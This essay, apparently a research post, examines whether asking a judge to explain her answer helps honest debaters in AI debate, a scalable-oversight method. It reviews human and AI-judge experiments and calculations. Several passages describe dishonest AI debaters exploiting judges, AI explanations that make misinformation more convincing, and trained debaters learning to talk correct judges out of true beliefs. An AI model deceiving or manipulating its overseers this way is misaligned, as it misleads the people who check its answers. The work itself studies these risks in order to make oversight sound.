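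*Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) offers some indirect support. In a guessing task with 500 participants, a computer chose one of two bags of red and blue balls. Participants knew each bag's contents and its chance of being chosen. They saw one or more balls drawn from the chosen bag and stated the probability that it was a particular bag. They then said how sure they were that the statistically correct answer lay within one percentage point of their own. For a given correct answer, the less sure participants were, the closer their stated probabilities tended to be to 50 percent.

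So people who doubt their own reasoning more tend to hold less extreme beliefs, at least in problems about balls in bags. When the researchers made some of the problems harder, for instance by giving the numbers as algebraic expressions, people became less sure and their answers moved further towards the middle. But no one in these experiments explained a mechanism, and Enke and Graeber take no position on whether noticing one's possible errors causes the answers to move.

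### Surprising truths are hard to explain too

Lowering a judge's confidence is useful only if it mainly lowers her confidence in false answers. We might expect this because a true account describes something that really happens, so every further question about it has an answer, while a false account must fail at some step. A judge who keeps explaining should therefore reach a step she can't explain more often when she is wrong.

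*How causal information affects decisions* gives this case a little support. People answered questions about managing diabetes and weight, then rated their confidence. On the diabetes question, very confident people had nearly six times the odds of answering correctly that somewhat confident people had. The difference on the weight question was smaller and could have been chance. If working through a question gives people some idea of whether they know the answer, their confidence afterwards should help predict whether they are right. But the study didn't select questions whose wrong answers feel right, and nobody had to explain a mechanism before rating their confidence.

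The symmetry objection is that a judge can fail to explain a truth just as easily as a falsehood, and perhaps more easily when the truth is surprising. The seasons are an example. The Earth's axis is tilted by 23.5 degrees and keeps pointing in the same direction as the Earth goes round the Sun, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for part of the year and away from it for another. The hemisphere leaning towards the Sun gets more direct sunlight and has summer. According to Sherin and colleagues, even scientifically literate adults have trouble with this explanation, and few university students can state it fully correctly.

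One of their students, Mark, began with the tilt. He didn't explain how the tilt favours different places at different times, and he seemed to think it matters because it brings part of the Earth closer to the Sun. If a dishonest debater asked him for a full mechanism, he would probably do worse than Angela did with her false one. The debater could also ask him why July and August are often hotter than June, when the northern hemisphere leans most directly towards the Sun. The reason is that land and sea take time to warm up, but Mark may not know that.

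The ice cube question has the same problem. The false answer can be explained in one sentence, "The bubble took up room," but the true answer requires the judge to know what determines how much water a floating object pushes aside.

This problem is systematic. An honest debater would want to use the tactic on questions where the judge finds a false answer plausible, and false answers are often plausible because people can easily tell a causal story about them. On these questions, trouble explaining an answer might even be a sign that it's true. Suppose judges get stuck on 80 percent of the true answers and only 50 percent of the false ones. A judge who gets stuck should then multiply her odds that her answer is true by 80/50, or 1.6, though she would no doubt feel less confident.

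These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The usual experiments on the illusion can't measure them, because they ask questions like "How does a zipper work?", where participants don't already believe a false answer that they must defend.

Earlier research on children also gives a reason to doubt that explaining helps. Sherin and colleagues review a dispute over what young children think about the shape of the Earth. When interviewers asked open questions and had children draw, many children seemed to believe that the Earth was, for example, shaped like a pancake or hollow with people inside. When other researchers let children choose among several answers or models, the children answered more accurately, though less consistently. Direct comparisons confirmed that the method affected the answers. In a debate, the judge chooses between answers, but a request to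 explain is an open question. If adults behave like these children, which is far from certain, asking a judge to explain might lead her to give her intuitive theory when she could have recognised the correct answer.

One reply to the symmetry objection changes the tactic, so that the debaters answer further questions once the judge gets stuck. On this view, the honest debater can keep answering questions about the true account, while the dishonest debater must eventually invent something. The judge's inability to explain the tilt therefore matters less if the honest debater can explain it to her and the explanation survives questioning. But this reply relies on the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which explanation requests were supposed to help with but can't prove.

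### The weight of the honest debater's evidence

The last premise is that a judge who has discovered her ignorance will listen more carefully, because she no longer thinks she knows the answer. The experiments with economists gave this premise weak support at best, and Humiston found that people who had explained a policy were less moved by an argument about it.

The tactic can survive without this premise, as a small calculation shows. It can't survive the opposite effect if that effect is large.

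Odds are convenient here because evidence multiplies them. A judge who thinks the false answer is four times as likely as the true one holds it at odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable it would be if one answer were true than if the other were. If the honest debater's evidence favours the true answer with a likelihood ratio of 3, the judge should divide her odds by 3. In logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, her final log-odds for the false answer are

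log(final odds) = log(4) − log(3).

Suppose the explanation request halves her initial log-odds. Half of log(4) is log(2), so she now favors the false answer 2 to 1, or 67 percent. She is less confident, but if the debate ended there, her verdict would be the same. The table shows what happens after she hears the evidence, both when she gives it full weight and when the request also halves the log-weight she gives it, so that a likelihood ratio of 3 counts as √3, or about 1.73.

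| Effect of the request | Odds for the false answer before the evidence | The evidence divides the odds by | Final probability of the false answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 4 to 1 | 3 | 57% | Wrong |
| Halves her initial log-odds | 2 to 1 | 3 | 40% | Right |
| Halves her initial log-odds and the evidence's log-weight | 2 to 1 | 1.73 | 54% | Wrong |

In the second row, she only has to give the evidence the weight she would have given it anyway. In the third row, the request has made her much less certain without changing her verdict. In general, a request that shrinks her initial log-odds and the weight of the evidence by the same proportion moves her towards 50 percent but never past it. In this example, a request that halves her initial log-odds changes her verdict only if the evidence keeps more than about 63 percent of its log-weight.

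Enke and Graeber's results give some idea of what these proportions might be. People who were certain of their own reasoning gave the initial log-odds a weight of 0.69 and the log of the evidence a weight of 0.37, although the correct weight for both is 1. For people who were 50 percent uncertain, the estimates imply weights of about 0.43 and 0.27, which are about 38 percent and 28 percent lower. If we apply those reductions to the judge, her odds drop from 4 to about 2.4 and the evidence divides them by about 2.2, so she still narrowly favors the false answer, with 52 percent confidence.

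We shouldn't read much into the narrow miss. The weights are estimates from correlations, and the initial odds in the bag task were numbers on a screen, which people may give up more readily than beliefs they have held since childhood. The more useful finding is that doubt went with less attention to both kinds of information, so a debater can't assume that a judge who doubts her own view will put more trust in the debate.

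### The same sums for a true belief

Nothing in the table depends on which answer is true. Suppose the judge gives odds of 4 to 1 that the water level stays the same when the ice melts, which is correct. The dishonest debater asks her for a full mechanism, she gets stuck on displacement, and her odds fall to 2 to 1. The debater then presents a misleading argument about the air bubble, and she gives it a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the wrong answer. Without the request, she would have ended at 57 percent for the true answer. With it, she ends at 40 percent and gives the wrong verdict.

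The honest debater may have better evidence on average, since it doesn't have to invent any. If so, a judge will do better by relying less on her initial belief and more on the debate, as long as the debate is more reliable than that belief.

A well-calibrated judge would do worse if she were talked down from odds of 4 to 1. Four in five of the answers she holds at those odds are true, and after genuine evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 against one of them, it is still true 57 percent of the time. A request that makes her switch would therefore cause more mistakes than it prevents. Switching would reduce her mistakes only if fewer than three in four of those answers were true.

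That condition is fairly easy to meet. Given how often people are wrong about answers they call absolutely certain, someone who is 80 percent sure could well be right less than three-quarters of the time. On questions chosen because intuition misleads people, they could be right much less often. The tactic therefore suits judges who are overconfident about a particular kind of question, but does harm when their first impressions are sound.

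Both debaters will often know which kind of question they are dealing with. If explanation requests can make judges abandon beliefs, systems trained to win will learn to use them against judges who start out right. Allowing only honest debaters to make these requests would not help, because the judge would first have to know which debater is honest.

### Asking about both answers

Asking the judge to explain both answers could make the tactic fairer. In Hirt and Markman's experiments, explaining a second possibility undid the effect of explaining the first, provided the second was believable. But when the true answer is surprising, the judge may struggle to explain it. If the question is what causes the seasons, she may write a tidy paragraph about the Earth's distance from the Sun and then half a sentence about its tilt, and she could reasonably conclude that the distance account is better.

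The debaters could explain their own answers first, and then the judge would explain both in her own words. That would at least give her the pieces of the true account. But being able to repeat an account doesn't make it correct, and the trainee teachers felt they understood force just as well after the false video as after the correct one.

It would be better to ask her how each answer accounts for the same awkward fact. The tilt explains why the hemispheres have opposite seasons, because when one leans towards the Sun the other leans away. Even Mark's faulty version of the tilt account predicts this, but the distance account can't. The judge would then be comparing how well the two answers fit a piece of evidence, which is what a likelihood ratio measures, rather than how fluently she can write about them. The dishonest debater will suggest a fact that seems awkward for the true answer,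 so each side would need the chance to propose a fact and reply to the other's.

### Asking the opposing debater

The honest debater could also ask its opponent, instead of the judge, to explain the false answer. An AI system that says summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun would have to say when that is and why Australia has winter in July. The honest debater can challenge each claim it makes, as with the false count of primes. The judge doesn't have to feel ignorant, so this variant avoids any harm that the feeling might do to her willingness to weigh arguments. A dishonest debater wouldn't gain much by asking the honest one the same question, since a true answer should have a mechanism that the honest debater can give.

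The danger is that the judge will find the false explanation convincing. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation* (2024) describes this problem in its title.

Explanations can raise people's opinion of a system even when they should lower it. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), people judged AI systems that answered questions about pictures and had trouble with colour. The researchers expected the systems' explanations to make this weakness obvious. Instead, people who saw explanations rated the systems' grasp of colour higher than people who didn't, and the median rating of overall competence rose from 1 to 2, even though the answers were wrong. Both medians were low, so most people still didn't think the systems were good.

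People in that study had no opponent to point out the errors. In a debate, the honest side can reply, and a specific false explanation gives it more to attack than a bare assertion does. Experiments with actual debates would have to test whether this outweighs the explanation's persuasive effect. This variant does not use the illusion of explanatory depth. If it works, it will be because the false answer has to survive questioning, regardless of what the judge thinks of her own understanding.

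### Having the protocol ask

In the last variant, the rules require every judge to explain the answer she favours before either side speaks, so neither debater can choose to raise doubts only when that helps its side. The judge can't treat the request as a hint that she is wrong, because every judge gets it. She also won't suspect a trick, as she might if a debater began by testing her.

A rule requiring judges to explain their beliefs applies equally to true and false ones, so it would help overall only if judges are usually overconfident on the questions that reach debate. Debate organizers could check this beforehand on questions with known answers by recording how often judges are right when they say they are 80 percent sure. If they are right 80 percent of the time, the protocol should not try to lower their confidence.

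The request would also have to be worded generally. "Explain step by step how your answer works" may stop a judge who believes that dim light damages the eyes, but one who believes that distance from the sun causes the seasons will answer it easily. Questions like the one about Australia require someone who knows both the subject and the judge's mistake. The protocol could ask for the first explanation and let the debaters follow up, but both would learn what she thinks and where she hesitated, so the honest debater could aim its argument at the weak step and the dishonest one could repair it. For only the honest debater to benefit, the judge would have to be able to tell a repair from a correction, which she couldn't do at the start.

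## What experiments with AI debaters, questioners and judges show

No published debate experiment seems to have had a debater ask the judge to explain how her answer works. When anyone asks questions in these experiments, the judge questions the debaters. But some researchers recorded judges' answers and confidence before the debate, which shows how people who started out less sure of a false answer responded to the debate. Other researchers tested whether AI models, which often stand in for human judges, become less sure of an answer after reasoning about it.

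### Questions from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see. The debates had no fixed length, so debaters had to be ready to defend an answer until the judge was convinced. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used language models as debaters, again with a text that only they could read. The judge could pick out part of the problem, ask for clarification or question either debater. Non-expert human judges reached up to 88 percent accuracy on hard reading-comprehension questions, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

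These results support questioning the opposing debater, since a lying debater has to keep answering. They are less informative about a judge who already finds the false answer plausible. A judge who hasn't read a story usually has no strong opinion about what happens in it, so the debaters mostly give her facts she lacked. But if a judge already has a theory, such as that a melting ice cube lowers the water level, the honest debater has to persuade her to give it up.

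### Judges who start with a belief

Rahman and colleagues chose claims about Covid-19 because people already have beliefs about them. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics as judges. Each judge read a claim, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, then marked it true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them in each round.

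At the end, the judge gave her final answer and, as requested, wrote down her reasons for it. By then it was too late for either debater to use what she wrote.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates. In 448 consultancy sessions, each with a single adviser, it went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. The adviser still had a lot of influence, because judges gave up a correct answer about half the time when the adviser argued against it. So people can abandon a belief under pressure without finding anything wrong with it.

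The debate results also differ by how confident the judges were at the start.

| Confidence before the debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 11.8% | 76.7% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 20.2% | 66.7% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 13.1% | 70.7% |

Judges who were less confident in a wrong answer gave it up more often, which the proposal depends on. But moderately confident judges also gave up right answers more often than strongly confident ones.

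A rough calculation shows how these two effects might balance. The published rates imply that about 70 percent of the strongly confident answers were initially right. If a request for an explanation made all of those judges moderately confident, and they then responded to the debate as the moderately confident judges did, they would keep about 80 percent of their right answers and correct 50 percent of their wrong ones. Their final accuracy would be 0.70 × 80 + 0.30 × 50 = 71 percent, the same as they achieved without the request.

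If the request instead reduced their confidence to the lowest band, the same calculation gives about 80 percent. But the percentages in that row are consistent with a group of only about 30 debates, so they are very uncertain. A judge who loses confidence because of a debater also may not behave like one who was less confident from the start, who may know less about the subject or may have been given a harder claim.

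*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used scientific topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judges chose between two statements, rated their confidence, and read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides. They couldn't ask questions. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate but did not improve with consultancy.

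Some of that rise may come from the low starting point, because judges who had guessed again would have averaged 50 percent. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which is too few to show clearly that 57.6 percent is better than guessing. Judges with low initial confidence gained about four percentage points more than the others, though this could also be due to chance.

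Another group of judges in that study came closer to explaining their answers. After reading the debate, they discussed it for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator to keep the conversation going. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. Putting their views into words for other people doesn't seem to have exposed many mistakes. However, nobody asked them for a mechanism, and they had already read both sides.

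### Considering both answers, and looking things up

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested something similar to asking a judge about both answers. They gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them talk to a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 percent of the time. The participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

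Reading both sides made people more accurate on questions where the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. We'd expect this pattern from anything that makes people less inclined to accept a plausible answer. Such reluctance helps when the answer is false, but the model's answer was true on most of these questions.

In a second study, participants read long answers from the model and could check them online. They became more confident in the answers after checking, even when the answers were wrong. So online research can raise people's confidence in particular answers as well as their opinion of their own knowledge. A judge who looks up melting ice during a debate may become more confident that the water level falls.

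### Evidence and questions from an AI

An AI can change people's minds without first making them feel ignorant. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The title of their follow-up paper, *Just the facts*, suggests that people are persuaded mostly by the evidence in these conversations. If so, an honest debater might do better to use its limited turns to present evidence about floating ice than to ask for an explanation.

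The Covid-19 debates fit this suggestion. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models look for persuasion strategies that Costello's team had listed. Both models detected conflicting evidence in the debaters' arguments for about 67 percent of claims, but found encouragement to think critically for only 25 to 28 percent. Emotional appeals were rare. The researchers didn't vary the strategies, though, so we can't tell from the counts which ones worked.

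In consultancy, advisers who argued for the wrong answer encouraged critical thinking more often than advisers who argued for the right one (20 versus 15 percent with sceptical judges, and 23 versus 15 percent with other judges). These differences are small and depend on labels assigned by AI models. Still, they give a judge no reason to take an invitation to examine her reasoning as a sign that the debater is honest.

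Danry and colleagues (2023) combined evidence with questioning by having an AI turn its explanations into questions. Such a question contains a hint about where the mistake is, like the question about Australian winters. If these questions help people, that is evidence for pointed questions from someone who knows the answer, but it doesn't show whether people notice their mistakes when the request contains no hint.

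### When the judge is an AI

Training AI systems through debate requires many verdicts, and human verdicts are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker language model as the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared debate and consultancy with letting the weak model answer alone. When the judge could read everything the debaters could, debate did little better than the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. This happened both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model.

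In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and its verdict is used as a training reward. Debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It made no difference on code and logic tasks where the critic had no such advantage.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave AI judges a true or false belief about the topic before the debate to see whether the debate would correct it.

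| Judge | True belief: accuracy before and after | False belief: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |

Hearing both sides made Claude Sonnet 4's false beliefs slightly stronger, but it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent when that model held a false belief.

The results are hard to interpret because the judges were instructed to hold these beliefs. They were free to change their view, but a judge that kept the false answer may have been following the instruction to answer from its assigned perspective rather than failing to see a good argument. Judges given no belief usually knew the answers already. Among these judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the fall could be due to chance.

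AI judges also discussed their answers in panels. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 shared their main points and replied to each other, those in the minority often gave in to the majority. Judges outnumbered two to one gave up a right answer 25.8 percent of the time and a wrong one 17.7 percent of the time. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. Both differences may be due to chance in panels of three, but the reversal was clear in panels of seven. So making AI judges state their reasons can increase agreement without improving accuracy.

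### Whether a model becomes less sure after explaining

To use an explanation request on an AI judge, we need to know how writing an explanation affects its confidence. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, ran the closest counterpart to the standard psychological task. Kale asked models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for the probability that they would answer a question correctly. The models then answered the question and estimated the probability that their answer was right.

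The second estimates were usually better calibrated, or closer to how often the models were right. The improvement was modest, and largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal that it is harder than it looked. A model's calibration could improve because it became less confident in its wrong answers, more confident in its right ones, or both, so we can't infer from better calibration alone that confidence fell.

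The two estimates also concern different things. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that confidence before reasoning is an estimate of whether the model will solve the problem, while confidence afterwards is about one particular answer. If a model gives itself a 70 percent chance of solving physics problems like the ice cube one, and then gives 95 percent confidence in the answer it reaches, the first estimate was not necessarily wrong. The zipper ratings are a little similar, since people may have been thinking about how to use a zipper at first and about its parts later.

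In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), reasoning models often stated confidence above 85 percent, particularly for incorrect answers, and became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer. When the models examined their own reasoning before rating their confidence again, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These particular results may not hold for newer models.

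*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) seems to contradict this. When a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 answered without any written reasoning, its stated confidence was a poor predictor of whether it was right, but it became a much better predictor when the model reasoned for longer.

Both findings can be true. Suppose a model states 80 percent confidence in every answer before reasoning, then 99 percent in right answers and 90 percent in wrong ones afterwards. Its confidence now helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it is also further above its true accuracy. A judge like this would be more useful to someone comparing its confidence across many questions, but harder for an honest debater to persuade on any one of them.

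Some evidence suggests that explaining directly raises confidence. *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning* (2023) measured the probability that an early OpenAI model assigned to an answer that followed an explanation of it. The average was 99.96 percent when the model had written the explanation itself and 89.05 percent when a person had. This resembles the firefighter experiments, but the high probability needn't reflect any judgement about whether the answer is true, because a text that leads up to an answer makes that answer the obvious way to continue.

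Stated confidence may have little to do with the quality of an answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small set of components inside language models. When different answers were swapped in, those components responded to whichever answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct. If an AI judge's confidence works this way, it is not obvious how a bad explanation would lower it.

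### Doubt from an explanation and doubt from a challenge

If an AI judge became less confident after a debater asked it to explain, it might only have taken the request as a hint that it was wrong. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025), a study of models that read images as well as text, treats asking for an explanation and suggesting that the answer is wrong as separate methods. One prompt asks the model to explain its answer before it rates its confidence, and another tells it, "I don't think your answer is right."

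Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how strongly models react to disagreement alone. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it another model's answer and how often that model was right. The other model was invented, so the researchers could set both. They measured Gemma's confidence by the probability it gave to each option, not by a number it stated.

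They could therefore calculate how far the model ought to have moved. If it is 80 percent confident and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees, its new confidence should be

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63 percent.

This is a fall of 17 points. When the model couldn't see its earlier answer, disagreement lowered its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as it should have, on average. In this example, an overreaction of that size would lower the model's confidence to about 37 percent, and it would switch to the other answer. The model reacted to agreement almost exactly as it should have.

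Gemma even changed its answer in response to advice that was no better than chance. When an adviser that was right 50 percent of the time on two-option questions disagreed with it, Gemma changed its answer more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77 percent.

When faced with disagreement, the model switched answers 39 percent of the time if it could see its earlier answer, compared with 85 percent if the researchers hid it. The model wasn't just copying what it saw, because when the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one in a separate test on which of two numbers was even, it usually changed that answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a related comparison, in which a model rates the same answer either as its own or as something the user wrote.

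Asking an AI judge for an explanation could set off both reactions. The judge may take the request as disagreement, which would make it too ready to give up its answer. But once it has written an explanation, it can see its answer alongside an argument for it, which would make it less willing to change that answer. Kumaran and colleagues didn't ask for explanations, so we don't know which reaction would be stronger. Either could happen without the judge finding anything wrong with its account of the ice cube.

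This also makes an average fall in confidence hard to interpret, because a model that changes its answers in response to disagreement will abandon true answers as well as false ones.

### Explaining without getting stuck

A person who tries to explain a zipper lowers her rating of her own understanding after getting stuck. A language model may never get stuck in that way, because it can always produce a next word. Writing a false sentence such as "the air pocket opens and the displaced volume collapses" need not be harder for it than writing a true one. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared models' reasoning with what learners said while working on problems. The models wrote much more, in longer sentences, and their reasoning was fluent and coherent. The learners' reasoning was fragmented and exploratory, as we would expect from people who keep running into gaps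 in their understanding.

A model's explanation may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that when someone asks a model to explain an output, the model just runs again and produces more text. On this view, writing an explanation doesn't let the model inspect its earlier reasoning, so it can't be relied on to reveal a missing step in that reasoning. People also invent reasons after the fact, but a person explaining how a zipper works is at least testing whether she can describe the mechanism now.

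Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested whether models' explanations matched what the models could do. The models had to make compiled programs run better and tune the settings of machine-learning systems. When they could see little of what determined the results, they often chose actions that worked but explained them wrongly. When they could see more, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. The explanations were equally coherent in both cases, so a reader couldn't have told from the text which failure had occurred.

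Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) studied a similar mismatch in models that explain a concept correctly but fail to apply it. An AI judge might correctly state that a floating object displaces its own weight in water, yet still say that the water level falls when the ice melts. Asking for the principle would then not help the honest debater. The debater would have to ask the judge to work out how much water the ice cube displaces and how much water it melts into.

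Models can also describe their own mistakes well without judging any better. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers asked six recent models to identify the answer a teenager had written and then to explain their errors. The models blamed the text or the set-up only four times in 603 sessions, but the model that described the bias most fluently was also the most subject to it. Each session ended after the explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether explaining would have improved the model's next attempt.

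A model may still have some information about its own ignorance. Kale trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of five open models to predict whether their answers were right. On factual and logical questions, the classifiers' calibration error was little more than half that of the models' stated confidence. So a model's internal activity may reflect a gap in its knowledge even when its explanation reads smoothly, but a debater who sees only the text can't use that activity to find the gap.

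A model's uncertainty can still show when it answers the same question more than once. *Read Your Own Mind* gives the example of a model that answers A with 100 percent confidence and, when asked again, answers B with 95 percent, so the problem appears only when the answers are compared. In the same paper, a separate model read DeepSeek's written reasoning and estimated whether the answer was right, and its estimates were as reliable as DeepSeek's own stated confidence. An honest debater might therefore learn as much from an AI judge's reasoning as the judge does, and could aim its evidence at the doubtful step even if the judge's confidence never fell.
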